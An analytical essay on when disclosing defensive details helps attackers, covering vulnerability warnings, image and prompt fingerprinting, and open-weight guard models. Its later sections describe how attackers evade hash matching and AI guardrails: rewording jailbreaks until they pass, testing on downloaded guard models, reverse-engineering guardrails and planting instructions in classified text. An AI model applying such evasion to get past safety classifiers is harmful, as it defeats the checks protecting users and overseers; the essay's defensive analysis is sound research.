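Peter Swire, an American law professor, tried to explain why people who protect computers tend to favour openness while soldiers tend to favour secrecy. In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004), he separates how much disclosing something about a defence helps attackers from how much it helps defenders. Each effect can be low or high, which gives four cases.

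| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain: disclosure hardly matters | Open source: publish |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military: keep it secret | Information sharing: tell selected defenders |

Swire also explains why a secret that works well in war may fail on a computer network. A pit hidden under leaves may stop the first soldier who walks that way, but not the hundredth if the others have seen what happened. Secrecy becomes less effective faster when attackers can try many times, learn from each attempt and share what they learn. It lasts longer if defenders can change the defence between attacks. Attackers can try an enormous number of times to get past a firewall or break a popular program, so hiding how it works usually helps little.

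An unpatched flaw fits the information-sharing case because attackers and security vendors can both make good use of the details. Once the patch is out, attackers can work out much of this information themselves, so further disclosure helps them less and the flaw moves towards the open-source case. On this reading, the 2012 leak did limited harm because it became public after the patch was released, while a leak of the SharePoint details would have come before the patch.

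Mandiant's indicators look like the open-source case, because APT1 already knew its own servers and files. But the group did learn that defenders had found them, and it replaced its servers in response. Swire's framework can count this as help to attackers, but it includes no method for weighing three months of disruption against the loss of a way to watch the group. A company that wants to block an intruder today could weigh them differently from an investigator trying to identify the intruder.

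Mitra and Ransbotham found that full disclosure made attacks come earlier without clearly making them more numerous, so it evidently helped attackers in one respect and may have helped defenders in another. Swire's model is most useful for showing which quantities to measure. It can't show whether a particular group is trustworthy enough for the information-sharing case to apply, which was the point in dispute with MAPP.

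### Tiers and markings

Microsoft responds to leaks mainly by giving less information, or giving it later, to members it considers riskier. Under its July 2026 rules, members legally required to report flaws to a government get general information six hours before the patch, and no proof-of-concept code. Other new members get guidance 24 hours before the patch. Experienced members who have deployed protections and shared threat data can get it five days before, and a small invited group helps Microsoft test the guidance.

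The reason for limiting the number of early recipients is simple arithmetic. If each of *n* members has a chance *p* of leaking in a given year, independently of the others, then:

*chance of at least one leak* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each member had a 1% chance of leaking each year, a figure invented for illustration, a group of 47 would have about a 38% chance of a leak each year and a group of ten about 10%. A group of six, the number of companies that signed the Frontier Model Forum's agreement, would have about a 6% chance. MAPP's actual record is much better, with one confirmed leak since 2008, or roughly one per thousand members per year if membership stayed near 47. But that record includes only leaks that someone noticed and traced, so it might miss a member who quietly passed details to an intelligence service.

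Microsoft tiered its advance warnings before the SharePoint attacks. An earlier Microsoft page describes three levels, with earlier access for qualified partners, and the notices of 3 and 7 July went out five days and one day before the patch, like those of two current tiers. If a member leaked the SharePoint details, it was probably one notified on 24 June or 3 July, since a member notified on 7 July would have had less than a day to build and use an exploit. In that case, Microsoft had misjudged a company it trusted with early access.

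The 2025 restrictions rely less on such judgements. Microsoft spokesman David Cuddy said they applied to participants in countries where companies must report flaws to their governments, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025). A company under such a law may have to pass on the details even if its staff are honest. The restrictions also affect innocent companies, whose customers may get protection later as a result.

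That loss might be small. Sourcefire needed two hours with full details and eight with none, so a competent vendor given general information six hours ahead could well have a signature ready at or soon after the patch. Anyone who wanted to misuse the warning would have six hours before the patch instead of five days. If so, Microsoft could shorten the notice for everyone and give up little. But vendors also need time to check a new signature for false positives before sending it to millions of computers, and Sourcefire's figures don't seem to include that time.

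Many other groups that exchange warnings mark each one with a colour from the Traffic Light Protocol, a standard maintained by FIRST, an international association of incident response teams. Red means only the people who receive the warning may see it. Amber lets recipients pass it to those who need it in their own organisation and among its clients, and a stricter form excludes the clients. Green allows sharing within the wider security community, and clear allows publication. The markings prevent honest mistakes about who may see what, and they let senders share warnings they would otherwise have withheld.

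There is no good evidence that either Microsoft's controls or the Traffic Light Protocol's colour labels prevent leaks. No confirmed leak followed after Microsoft tightened its controls in May 2012, but there had been only one before. Microsoft keeps some of its precautions confidential, which makes sense but prevents outsiders from judging them. The colour labels do not technically stop recipients from passing information on. A recipient who ignores them risks exclusion from the group, much as Microsoft excluded DPTech for breaching its non-disclosure agreement, but only if the sender can trace the leak.

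## Shared fingerprints of images and prompts

Microsoft's advance warnings were dangerous because they had to explain how a flaw worked for vendors to write good signatures for it. Companies that want to block copies of a known image can share only a fingerprint of it and keep the image itself private. Technology companies have pooled fingerprints of child abuse images and terrorist videos for years, and in 2025 researchers at Microsoft proposed a similar system for malicious prompts.

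### How approximate matching works

An ordinary file fingerprint changes completely if a single pixel changes, so it finds only exact copies. To find altered copies, companies need a fingerprint that changes only a little when the picture changes a little. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, gives an example in its *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022). A program converts a photo to greyscale, divides it into 25 squares, and writes a 1 for each square that is brighter than average and a 0 for each darker one. Those 25 digits are the fingerprint, and nearly all of them should stay the same if the photo is saved in another format.

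Two items match when their fingerprints differ in no more than a set number of bits. Facebook's algorithm PDQ produces a fingerprint of 256 bits, each a one or a zero. *PDQ & TMK + PDQF* (Dalins, Wilson and Boudry, 2019) reports that PDQ's developers recommend treating two images as a match if no more than 30 bits differ. Unrelated images differ in about 128 bits on average, because each bit has an even chance of agreeing. If the bits were independent coin tosses, the standard deviation would be 8, so two unrelated images would have to fall about 12 standard deviations below the average to match by accident. Real images are less random, since many share a layout such as a head against a plain background, but the margin is still wide.

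Raising the threshold catches more heavily altered copies but also matches more harmless images. The choice of threshold matters even when no one is trying to evade detection. Dalins and colleagues tested PDQ on 225,887 images from Australian police investigations. It matched 99.96% of them after a change of file format but missed just over half after a more intrusive edit.

### A restricted algorithm and a public one

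Microsoft released PhotoDNA, the best-known image fingerprint, in 2009. It is free for child protection organisations, but users must sign a licence and may not disclose how it works. PDQ, another image fingerprint, is public. Facebook's *Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer* (2019) announced its release that August, together with an algorithm for video.

Platforms can get the list of banned images only under contract, even if the fingerprinting algorithm is public. But people who want to spread a known video already have it and can guess that it is on the list. With a public algorithm, they can privately compare an altered copy's fingerprint with the original's. If the algorithm is restricted, they have to upload the copy to see whether it is detected, unless they obtain the software.

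Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks*, tested PhotoDNA and PDQ on 100 images, allowing up to 5,000 attempts per image and limiting how much the picture could change. They evaded PhotoDNA for up to 92% of the images and PDQ for at most 1%. An earlier study they cite evaded PDQ for 73% of images, but allowed up to eight million attempts.

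PDQ probably looks stronger in this test than it would in use. Madden and colleagues counted an evasion only if at least 30% of the bits changed, which for PDQ means 77 bits. A platform that follows the recommended threshold stops matching at 31, so some attempts that failed in the test would have worked in practice. The researchers also left out attacks that exploit knowledge of an algorithm's inner workings, which Facebook made public when it published PDQ. They cite earlier work in which such attacks succeeded.

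So the study is decent evidence that secrecy didn't make PhotoDNA robust, but it doesn't rule out that publication weakened PDQ. Microsoft's non-disclosure agreements also didn't stop the researchers from getting a working copy of PhotoDNA, much as ISS's secrecy about its rules didn't prevent private tests of RealSecure.

Madden and colleagues also tried a defence in which the algorithm flips 10% of its bits at random. This cut the evasion rate for PhotoDNA from 92% to 27%, because the attacker could learn less from each attempt. The noise presumably makes ordinary matching somewhat less accurate.

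### The Christchurch video

In March 2019, a gunman attacked two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast the attack live on Facebook. The video had only about 4,000 views before Facebook removed it, but someone had already copied it. Facebook fingerprinted the original so that its systems would remove similar copies automatically.

Sonderby (2019), in *Update on New Zealand*, reported that Facebook removed about 1.5 million copies of the attack video in the first 24 hours and blocked more than 1.2 million of those at upload. According to Rosen, in *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack*, it removed the other 300,000 or so only after they had appeared on the site. About a fifth of the copies Facebook removed had therefore got past its first check, and these figures can't include copies it never caught.

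Facebook found more than 800 visually distinct versions of the video. Rosen, a vice president at the company, attributed these to two groups. A core group worked together to keep uploading versions edited to defeat detection. A much broader group unintentionally made matching harder by filming a television, recording a computer screen or cutting the video for a website. Rosen didn't say how many versions came from each group, so it's unclear how many of the 800 were deliberate evasions.

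At the time, Facebook had not published any of its matching software. People trying to evade it probably learned what worked by uploading copies and seeing which ones stayed up. Facebook responded by also matching the soundtrack when the picture had changed too much.

According to GIFCT's *Industry Cooperation* (2019), members of the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, which runs a shared database of fingerprints, also exchanged fingerprints of the 800 versions. One such fingerprint can match many copies. On Facebook alone there were nearly 1,900 copies for every distinct version, far more than for malware that a server alters with every download.

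Later attacks produced fewer versions. GIFCT's *Update on Glendale, AZ Shooting* (2020) reports 198 distinct videos with just under 1,200 fingerprints between them, about six each. After a shooting in Buffalo, New York, in May 2022, members added about 130 distinct videos and 740 images in a little over a day (GIFCT, 2022). That September, they added 49 videos and one image in a day after a shooting in Memphis (GIFCT, 2022). An incident in April 2023 involved one video with three fingerprints (GIFCT, 2023).

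All these incidents came after Facebook published PDQ, so there is no sign that publication led to a large increase in new versions. But the counts depend heavily on how many people wanted to share each video and how hard the platforms looked for it, so they can't show whether publication made evasion easier for the few who were trying.

Observers disagreed about how much the sharing achieved. Paul Ash, a New Zealand official who worked on the international response to Christchurch, told RNZ (2022) that the Buffalo video hadn't gone viral, partly because the forum had quickly activated its sharing protocol. The US civil rights group ADL reported that the footage had spread quickly across platforms, including some of the forum's members, and had been online for days. Both could be right, since a video can spread much less than the one from Christchurch and still be easy to find.

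The databases have kept growing. The forum's database held 408,000 distinct images, videos and texts in 2024, according to GIFCT (2025). The Internet Watch Foundation, a British non-profit that finds child abuse images and gets them removed, added 317,101 images and videos to its own list in 2025. GIFCT's *Our Impact in 2025* (2026) reports that Anthropic joined the forum in 2025, along with platforms such as TikTok and Snap.

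### Fingerprints of malicious prompts

Microsoft runs many separate AI services, and privacy rules prevent them from sharing users' prompts with one another. An attack that one service has detected can therefore go unnoticed in another for months. *BinaryShield* (Gill, Isak and Dressman, 2025) proposes that the services share fingerprints of these attacks instead of the prompts themselves. The paper focuses on prompt injection, text that gets a model to ignore its operator's instructions, and counts jailbreaks as a form of it.

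BinaryShield computes a fingerprint from a suspicious prompt in four steps:

1. It removes personal data, such as names and account numbers, and puts placeholders in their place.
2. An embedding model turns the remaining text into a long list of numbers, with similar lists for texts that have similar meanings. The main tests used 768 numbers.
3. BinaryShield reduces each number to one bit, a 1 if the number is positive and a 0 otherwise.
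4. It flips some of the bits at random, so that nobody can be sure any particular bit is correct.

A privacy setting *a* controls the last step, and lower values give more privacy:

*chance of flipping each bit* = 1 / (eᵃ + 1)

The main comparison uses a setting of 2.0, where eᵃ is about 7.39 and each bit has about a 0.119 chance of flipping. On average, about 92 of the 768 bits flip at that setting, while about 207 would flip at 1.0.

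The service then sends the fingerprint to the others, which compute fingerprints of their own prompts in the same way and look for close matches. Because both sides add noise, two fingerprints of the same prompt differ in about 161 bits on average (768 × 2 × 0.119 × 0.881), while two random fingerprints differ in about 384. A useful threshold has to lie between these values, and in one of the tests the best was 276.

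Gill and colleagues compared BinaryShield with SimHash, an older fingerprint that responds to the words in a text more than to its meaning. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of true matches a method finds with the share of its reported matches that are correct, and has a maximum of 1. Both methods scored close to 1 when the attacks differed from the originals by only a few synonyms, but when a language model had paraphrased the whole attack, BinaryShield scored 0.94 and SimHash 0.77.

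That test contained equal numbers of attack pairs and harmless pairs, unlike real traffic. BinaryShield found 95% of the true matches, and 92% of its reported matches were correct, which implies that it wrongly matched about 8% of the harmless pairs. At that rate, comparing one shared fingerprint with 100,000 harmless prompts would produce about 8,000 false matches. The true number could be much lower, because the test's harmless pairs each compared two ordinary prompts. A shared fingerprint describes an attack, which usually reads quite differently from normal conversation.

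In another test, where attacks were rare, the researchers hid fewer than a thousand paraphrased attacks among real chatbot conversations and searched for each one by its fingerprint. In a log of 100,000 entries, the closest match was correct for 79.2% of the attacks, and the correct match was among the five closest for 92.9%. Searching with the full embeddings, which offer no privacy, gave 85.3% and 96.5%, so protecting privacy reduced accuracy only slightly at this setting.

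This is a good result for an analyst who has time to read five candidates. It is less informative about automatic blocking, because every attack in the test had a counterpart in the log. In practice, many attacks on one service will never have reached another, and the search will still return the five closest prompts. The service then needs a threshold to decide whether any of them is a real match, which brings back the problem of false positives.

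### Variation without adaptation

The main weakness of these tests is how the researchers made the paraphrases. OpenAI's GPT-4o rewrote the attacks once, in advance, with no feedback on whether BinaryShield recognised the results. The score of 0.94 therefore measures how well the fingerprints work against variation like that from the people who filmed the Christchurch video off a television, but not against attackers like the core group that kept editing until its copies got through. A real attacker could have a model rewrite a prompt repeatedly until it escaped detection, and nobody has reported how many attempts that would take.

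Gill and colleagues acknowledge that another model might have produced paraphrases that were easier or harder to match. They also warn that the software may not remove all personal data and that their thresholds may not suit other attacks or organisations, and they note that all the prompts were in English. They didn't test whether someone could reconstruct a prompt from its fingerprint. In discussing limitations, they don't mention attackers who adapt to the fingerprints.

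Reconstruction is a concern because researchers have recovered text from full embeddings. Reducing an embedding's numbers to bits and adding noise must make this harder, but how much harder is unknown. Madden and colleagues trained a model to rebuild pictures from their fingerprints, and even its best results weren't good enough to recognise a face. That is encouraging, but it provides little evidence about text.

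### From one company to several

BinaryShield was designed for services within one organisation, which can all use the same software and answer to the same security staff. Rival developers would first have to agree on an embedding model, because fingerprints from different models can't be compared. If rewording a prompt then changed its embedding enough, it would no longer match the shared fingerprints at any company, although each company's own classifiers might still catch it.

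Rivals would probably also want more privacy, which would make the system much less useful. The researchers suggest settings of 2.0 to 2.5 for sharing inside an organisation, where other safeguards already exist. At the more private setting of 1.0, the closest match in a log of 50,000 entries was the right one for only 44% of attacks.

Even at 2.0, the random flips hide single bits better than they hide whole prompts. Anyone who has the embedding model and correctly guesses a prompt will find that about 88% of its bits match the fingerprint, compared with about half for unrelated text. A competitor couldn't read a prompt from its fingerprint, but could confirm a guess.

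An attacker who obtained the list could likewise check whether a particular jailbreak was on it, as botnet operators did when they looked up their own machines on spam blocklists, and could try new wordings in private. But a leaked list of fingerprints would not contain working attacks, as a leaked jailbreak repository would. Developers that already exchange jailbreaks through the Frontier Model Forum would gain most from fingerprints of prompts they can't share in full because real users wrote them.

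Fingerprints also make mistakes harder to correct. A company that receives one can read its own users' matching prompts, but not the prompt the sender flagged. If that prompt was harmless, other companies could start blocking similar requests without being able to see why it was flagged, much as antivirus makers copied Kaspersky's false detections. Someone would have to read the matching prompts to notice the error.

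### A signed feed that anyone can download

Developers of free, open-source tools for detecting prompt injection don't see the attack traffic that large companies do, and commercial collections of attacks are private. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) describes a public feed meant to fill this gap. Thamilvendhan Munirathinam, an independent researcher who maintains one of these tools, prompt-shield, first published the paper in April 2026 and set out the feed's design in a revision that July.

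One publisher issues the feed and signs each release with a secret cryptographic key kept on an offline computer. Every copy of prompt-shield contains the matching public key and uses it to check the signature. If someone broke into the servers that distribute the feed and inserted a false entry, the software would reject it. This is a sensible protection against tampering, but it can't catch the publisher's own mistakes or keep the entries secret.

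According to prompt-shield's *Self-learning prompt injection detection engine for LLM applications*, the feed goes into a local store of past attacks, and the software checks new input for similarity to them. Raucle's *Sigstore for AI Threats* (2026) describes another signed feed for AI security, though Munirathinam knew of none. Each entry contains the pattern to block, its severity, its category and sometimes an expiry date. The feed is meant to let an analyst who finds a new jailbreak publish a pattern that others are blocking within hours. An attacker who downloads the feed can read the pattern as soon as defenders can, and see exactly which text triggers it.

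One detector in prompt-shield looks for known attack phrases and uses a public list of synonyms to recognise reworded versions. In Munirathinam's own experiments, it caught 19 of 20 test attacks, but none after Munirathinam reworded them to avoid every word on the list.

The test was small, covered one type of attack, and didn't measure time. It also didn't show how many attacks would have escaped if someone had reworded them without reading the list. That comparison matters most here because some of the drop from 19 to 0 might have happened anyway.

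Other detectors can make up for one that attackers have studied. In a separate test, Munirathinam wrote 20 attacks to exploit a published limitation of a different detector, which missed all of them. The full set of detectors in prompt-shield blocked all 20, and still blocked 14 with its learned classifier switched off. But the attacks targeted only one detector, and someone who had read the whole program could try to avoid several at once.

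Munirathinam assumes that attackers can read the code but not what each installation has learned from its own traffic. One optional component uses this difference by watching for a source that keeps sending inputs just below the blocking threshold, then lowering the threshold for that source. In a test, ten near misses led it to block an eleventh input that would otherwise have passed. This makes probing a live service riskier, but the component can't detect an attacker who tests prompts on a private copy of prompt-shield. That copy would lack the attacks an installation had stored from its own traffic, so the attacker couldn't be sure that a prompt that passed on the copy would also pass on the installation. Entries from the public feed don't add this uncertainty, because the attacker can load them too.

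## Guard models published with open weights

Large AI companies also publish detectors that attackers can download and test prompts on in private, as they can with prompt-shield. Meta offers Llama Guard, Google offers ShieldGemma, and OpenAI, IBM, NVIDIA and Alibaba have their own guard models. All of these models have open weights, meaning the company has published the numbers the model learned in training. Anyone with those numbers and a suitable computer can run the model without contacting its maker.

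### What defenders and attackers get

Llama Guard and ShieldGemma are language models fine-tuned to judge whether a message is harmful. A small company can run one alongside its chatbot and pay only for the computing. Otherwise it would have to buy a classifier, or collect thousands of labelled examples and train its own.

Outsiders can also look for a published model's faults. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten open guard models but left out OpenAI's and Anthropic's commercial classifiers because their terms of service restrict adversarial testing. This is one reason the public evidence on guard models' weaknesses is mostly about open ones.

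Some outsiders fix the faults they find. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, retrained Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and raised the share it caught of one difficult group of harmful requests from 24% to 89%. But the retrained model wrongly flagged 9% of harmless questions that contain violent-sounding words (such as how to "kill" a computer process), up from 0.4%. Retraining also gives a service a detector that differs from everyone else's, which may make evasions harder to reuse.

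Attackers get the same copy and can test on it as often as they like. Young ran 1,445 prompts through all ten models on a single graphics processor. Unlike Scan4You's customers, someone with a downloaded guard model doesn't need a testing service. They can also see the model's confidence in each verdict, which a live service doesn't have to reveal.

How much published weights help attackers depends on what they can already learn about closed detectors. Mutz and colleagues recovered some of RealSecure's secret rules. In *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-Engineering Attack*, Yao, Xia and colleagues (2025) report that they used the answers of three commercial AI services to imitate the services' guardrails, for less than $85 in fees. But probing a live service puts the attacker's accounts at risk, unlike testing a downloaded model.

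Publication is also permanent. ROOST, which promotes open-source tools for online safety, helped OpenAI prepare its guard model, gpt-oss-safeguard. ROOST's *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency* calls the model a shared resource that "can never be withdrawn or rolled back". This protects small services from losing a tool they depend on, but OpenAI can't take copies back from attackers or force services to update an old version. By contrast, part of Cylance's malware detector ran on the company's own servers, and Cylance could repair that part within days.

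### A public model that reads a private policy

OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025 in two sizes, under a licence that lets anyone use and modify it. The model reads a written policy together with each message, reasons about how the policy applies, and returns a verdict. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) contrasts this with conventional classifiers, which are never given the policy and have to infer it from labelled examples.

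Each service writes its own policy and can change it by editing the text, which could shorten the delay between hearing of a new jailbreak and blocking it. In the invented example of five developers, exposure doubled when four of them took until day 25 to retrain their classifiers. A company using gpt-oss-safeguard could add a paragraph to its policy the day it heard of the jailbreak, although it would still have to check for false positives. OpenAI uses an internal tool called Safety Reasoner in this way and says it can update policies faster than it could retrain a classifier.

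A service that uses gpt-oss-safeguard can keep its policy private even though the model's weights are public. Fogla and colleagues proposed a similar division for network detectors, with a public design and a secret choice at each installation. An attacker who downloads the model doesn't know exactly what a particular service prohibits, or which recent jailbreaks its policy describes. A prompt that passes when the attacker tests it against a guessed policy may fail under the real one.

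A private policy gives much less protection against the model's own mistakes. If gpt-oss-safeguard doesn't recognise the real request in a message, it will probably miss the violation under any sensible policy. Services also tend to prohibit much the same things, so an attacker's guess at a policy on weapons or hacking may be close enough to the real one.

Nobody seems to have measured how often an evasion found under one policy works under another. Karne provides the closest evidence, having tested the larger gpt-oss-safeguard with two policies, one based on Llama Guard's harm categories and the other on those of WildGuard, a guard model from the research institute Allen AI. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard missed 153 of 344 harmful requests with the first policy and 172 with the second. The similar totals suggest that much of the weakness lies in the model, but Karne doesn't report whether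 it missed the same requests both times.

The policy could also leak. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) tests whether users can get the models to repeat their confidential instructions. The larger model passed 99.3% of the time and the smaller one 86.7%. The test used the models as chatbots, which OpenAI advises against. A service that only blocks or allows messages doesn't show users the model's text, so its policy couldn't leak this way.

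It may matter more that the model has to read text written by attackers, which can include instructions meant to change its verdict. In a chatbot test of whether a user's message could override the operator's instructions, the larger model resisted the override 72.8% of the time and the smaller one 51.2%. OpenAI considers resistance to jailbreaks less important for these models because it recommends them only for internal use, where users don't talk to them directly. But attackers can still put instructions in the text the models classify. The report's jailbreak tests measure whether the models produce harmful text, so they don't show how often a jailbreak leads to a wrong verdict.

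OpenAI says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate than gpt-oss-safeguard, so a dedicated classifier may be better for complex risks. The company also says the model can take a lot of time and computing power, which makes it hard to run on all of a large platform's content.

In OpenAI's hardest test, where a model had to judge each message correctly under several policies at once, the larger version succeeded 46.3% of the time and the smaller one 43.6%, compared with 52.2% for Safety Reasoner. To limit computation, OpenAI internally uses small, fast classifiers to choose what Safety Reasoner reviews. In such a system, a message that the small classifier misses may never reach the reasoning model, however good the reasoning model's policy is.

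### Familiar and unfamiliar prompts

Of Young's 1,445 prompts, 1,300 came from public collections, including jailbreaks that had circulated since 2022 and 2023. Young wrote the other 145 for the study. Every guard model with results for both groups did worse on the new prompts, but the size of the drop varied widely.

| Guard model | Accuracy, public prompts | Accuracy, new prompts | Harmful public prompts caught (estimate) | Harmful new prompts caught (estimate) |
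|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 91% | 30% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84% | 38% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 34% | 25% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 22% | 19% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 50% | 49% |

Young's accuracy figures aren't quite a fair comparison, because about 500 of the public prompts were harmless but only 10 of the new ones were. A model that lets almost everything through gets the harmless prompts right, so it scores much higher on the public set. The last two columns correct for this by assuming that each model classified harmless prompts equally well in both sets.

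With this correction, most of Llama Guard's 26-point drop disappears. It missed the great majority of harmful prompts, familiar or not. Qwen3Guard's drop grows slightly. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B lost only 6.5 points of accuracy, but it caught only about half of the attacks, old or new, and wrongly flagged about a third of the harmless prompts.

Young suggests that some guard models may have trained on the same public prompts that the test used. Training adjusts a classifier's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels. The classifier can reach that point by learning what harmful requests have in common or by memorising the examples, and a test that reuses those examples can't show which one happened. For example, a spam filter tested on the cruise adverts it trained on could get a perfect score even if it had only learned to flag the word "cruise".

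A classifier that has mostly memorised its examples behaves like a list of signatures, catching known attacks and close copies of them. An attacker who knows which public collections it was trained on can use those collections as a rough list of what it will catch.

Young acknowledges that the results can't prove that any model trained on the test prompts. Young wrote few new prompts, with attacks in mind that seemed likely to succeed. Some of the prompts may not have been clearly harmful. One published example is a question about which security measures protect against social engineering (tricking people into giving away access), which many people would ask for legitimate reasons.

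The new prompts also stated their aims less openly than the old ones. Karne tested the effect of wording separately, using 647 harmful requests, each written in three versions with the same intent. Qwen3Guard flagged 99% of the bluntest versions and 40% of the least explicit. Wording alone could therefore explain much of Qwen3Guard's drop in Young's test, even if its training data did not include the public prompts.

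In either case, the high score on public prompts is weak evidence of how well the model would do against attackers who adapt. Developers could mislead themselves in the same way if they train on a shared jailbreak repository and then measure their progress on it.

### Why jailbreaks transfer between models

A jailbreak developed on one model sometimes works on another. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, studied what makes this likely. They gave 10,329 jailbreak prompts to 20 open-weight chat models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families and collected ten answers to each prompt. Another model scored each answer for how harmful and useful it was. They measured a jailbreak's strength against a chat model by averaging the scores of that chat model's answers.

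The researchers also measured how similarly the models represent text internally. For each of 10,000 harmless prompts, they found the 100 other prompts that a model's internal numbers placed closest to it, and then checked how far two models agreed:

*similarity* = neighbour pairs found in both models / neighbour pairs found in either

A jailbreak that was strong against one model was more likely to succeed against another, most reliably when the two models were similar. The 20 models make 380 pairs because each model can be the source or the target. No highly similar pair showed weak transfer, but jailbreaks also transferred well between some dissimilar models.

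Similarity between models seems to be a cause of jailbreak transfer as well as a sign of it. When the researchers trained one model to imitate another's answers to harmless questions, the two became more similar and jailbreaks transferred more often.

Angell and colleagues tested chat models and recommend separate classifiers as a remedy, because operators can inspect and upgrade them without changing the chat model. But many guard models are themselves modified chat models. Meta's Llama Guard and one of NVIDIA's guard models are both built on Llama. If the same relationship holds for guard models, an evasion that works on one should be more likely to work on another built from the same chat model.

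### Training on the same examples

When developers train their classifiers on jailbreaks they share with one another, each classifier should get better at catching those jailbreaks. But the classifiers may also become more alike, so an attack missing from the shared examples could get past all of them.

*Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to measure how much models share vulnerabilities. The score is the smallest number of different attacks needed to fool a chosen share of a group of models, divided by the size of the group. For 20 models and a target of 85%, the score is 0.05 if one attack fools 17 of them and 0.85 if each of the 17 needs its own attack.

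In a controlled experiment, researchers trained 20 classifiers of handwritten digits, with varied designs, on images labelled by one "teacher" model. It then took far fewer attacks to fool 85% of the group, but attacks on any single classifier succeeded about as often as before, so a company that tested only its own classifier would not have noticed the change.

The experiment used handwritten digits, which are very different from jailbreaks, and the attacks assumed full access to the models. The shared labels came from a single teacher, whereas AI developers could swap jailbreaks and label them independently. Still, the experiment isolates the effect of shared training better than anything available for misuse classifiers. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues also found lower scores for groups of language models trained on DeepSeek's or Claude's outputs than for the models they started from.

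In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) examined two public datasets used to train guard models and found that one superficial feature of the text appeared almost only in examples labelled harmless. When they added this feature to harmful answers, WildGuard, which was trained on one of the datasets, changed its verdict from harmful to harmless on 37.7% of those answers. Two guards trained on the other dataset did so on 16% and 22%.

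Two guards trained on a third dataset, with more varied harmless examples, changed only 5 to 6% of their verdicts, not much more than when the researchers inserted irrelevant text. With so few guards, other differences between them could explain part of the gap, but the gap fits the idea that a flaw in a shared dataset passes to every classifier trained on it.

Karne's retraining experiments show how well-meant additions to the training data can create such a flaw. When all the indirectly worded requests in the training data were harmful, Qwen3Guard began to flag 16% of harmless messages in that style. Adding harmless messages in the same style reduced this to about 1%. In another experiment, Karne retrained the model on the harmful requests in their original wording and added harmless requests that resembled harmful ones. The model then caught 4% of the difficult requests, down from 42%,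 because it had learned to treat indirect wording as a sign that a request was harmless.

A jailbreak repository contains only harmful examples, so developers who train on it without similarly styled harmless text risk many false positives. Developers would do better to share harmless examples in the same styles along with the jailbreaks.

### Whether guard models miss the same attacks

Guard models don't all give the same verdicts. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) used several of them as judges and measured their agreement on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Llama Guard and WildGuard scored 0.66, and the other pairs scored 0.47 and 0.48. *TRACE* (2026) tested 18 guard models and found very different balances between missed harm and false positives, but the same family of attacks reduced their accuracy the most overall. Disagreement alone doesn't show that two guards miss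 different attacks, because they may disagree mostly about harmless text.

In Young's test, at least seven of the ten models got each of 291 prompts wrong. If the models had missed harmful prompts independently of one another, at the rates Young reports, this would have happened with only about 140 prompts.

Karne measured how often a guard model and a chat model both fail to stop the same request. Blocking a request that the chat model would refuse anyway adds little, so Karne concentrated on 344 requests that Google's Gemma 4 refused when they were blunt but answered when they were less explicit. With each guard's threshold allowing it to wrongly flag 1% of ordinary messages, Llama Guard 3 missed 321 of the 344, Qwen3Guard 245, WildGuard 177 and gpt-oss-safeguard 153.

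The chance that two guards both miss a request depends on how often each one misses (*p*₁ and *p*₂) and on the correlation between their misses (*ρ*). Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the relationship:

*chance that both miss* = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

If the misses are unrelated, *ρ* is zero and the chance is *p*₁ times *p*₂. The last two columns of this table show the formula's results for Karne's counts.

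| Pair of guard models | Requests both missed | Expected if unrelated | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard and WildGuard | 166 | 126 | 0.51 |
| WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard | 108 | 79 | 0.34 |
| Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard | 240 | 229 | 0.29 |
| Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard | 175 | 165 | 0.23 |
| Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard | 121 | 109 | 0.16 |
| Llama Guard 3 and gpt-oss-safeguard | 144 | 143 | 0.03 |

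Both models in each of the six pairs missed the same requests more often than expected by chance. Different organisations built Qwen3Guard and WildGuard, yet Qwen3Guard missed 94% of the requests that WildGuard missed, compared with 71% of all requests in the group. gpt-oss-safeguard's misses overlapped least with Llama Guard's, even though its policy was based on Llama Guard's categories. The figures for gpt-oss-safeguard are less certain than the others because many of its verdicts changed between runs.

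Karne's own comparison used stricter thresholds and included three monitors that read the chat model's internal activity. In 15 of 21 pairs, both monitors missed the same request more often than expected by chance, though usually only slightly.

A service might respond by running two guards and blocking whatever either one flags. The best pair in Karne's test reduced the misses from 153 to 108, but raised the false positive rate to 1.8%. At that same rate, gpt-oss-safeguard alone missed 116, so adding the second guard prevented only eight more misses.

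Guards can also fail together because some requests are hard for any detector. Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked seven safeguards separately, only one of which was a guard model, and compared which harmful goals they could achieve against each. The overlap in goals achieved was not measurably greater for any pair of safeguards than for two runs of the same attack with no safeguard. Among pairs that did not include the guard model, differences in how easily the chat model could be led to each goal explained about 71% of the remaining association.

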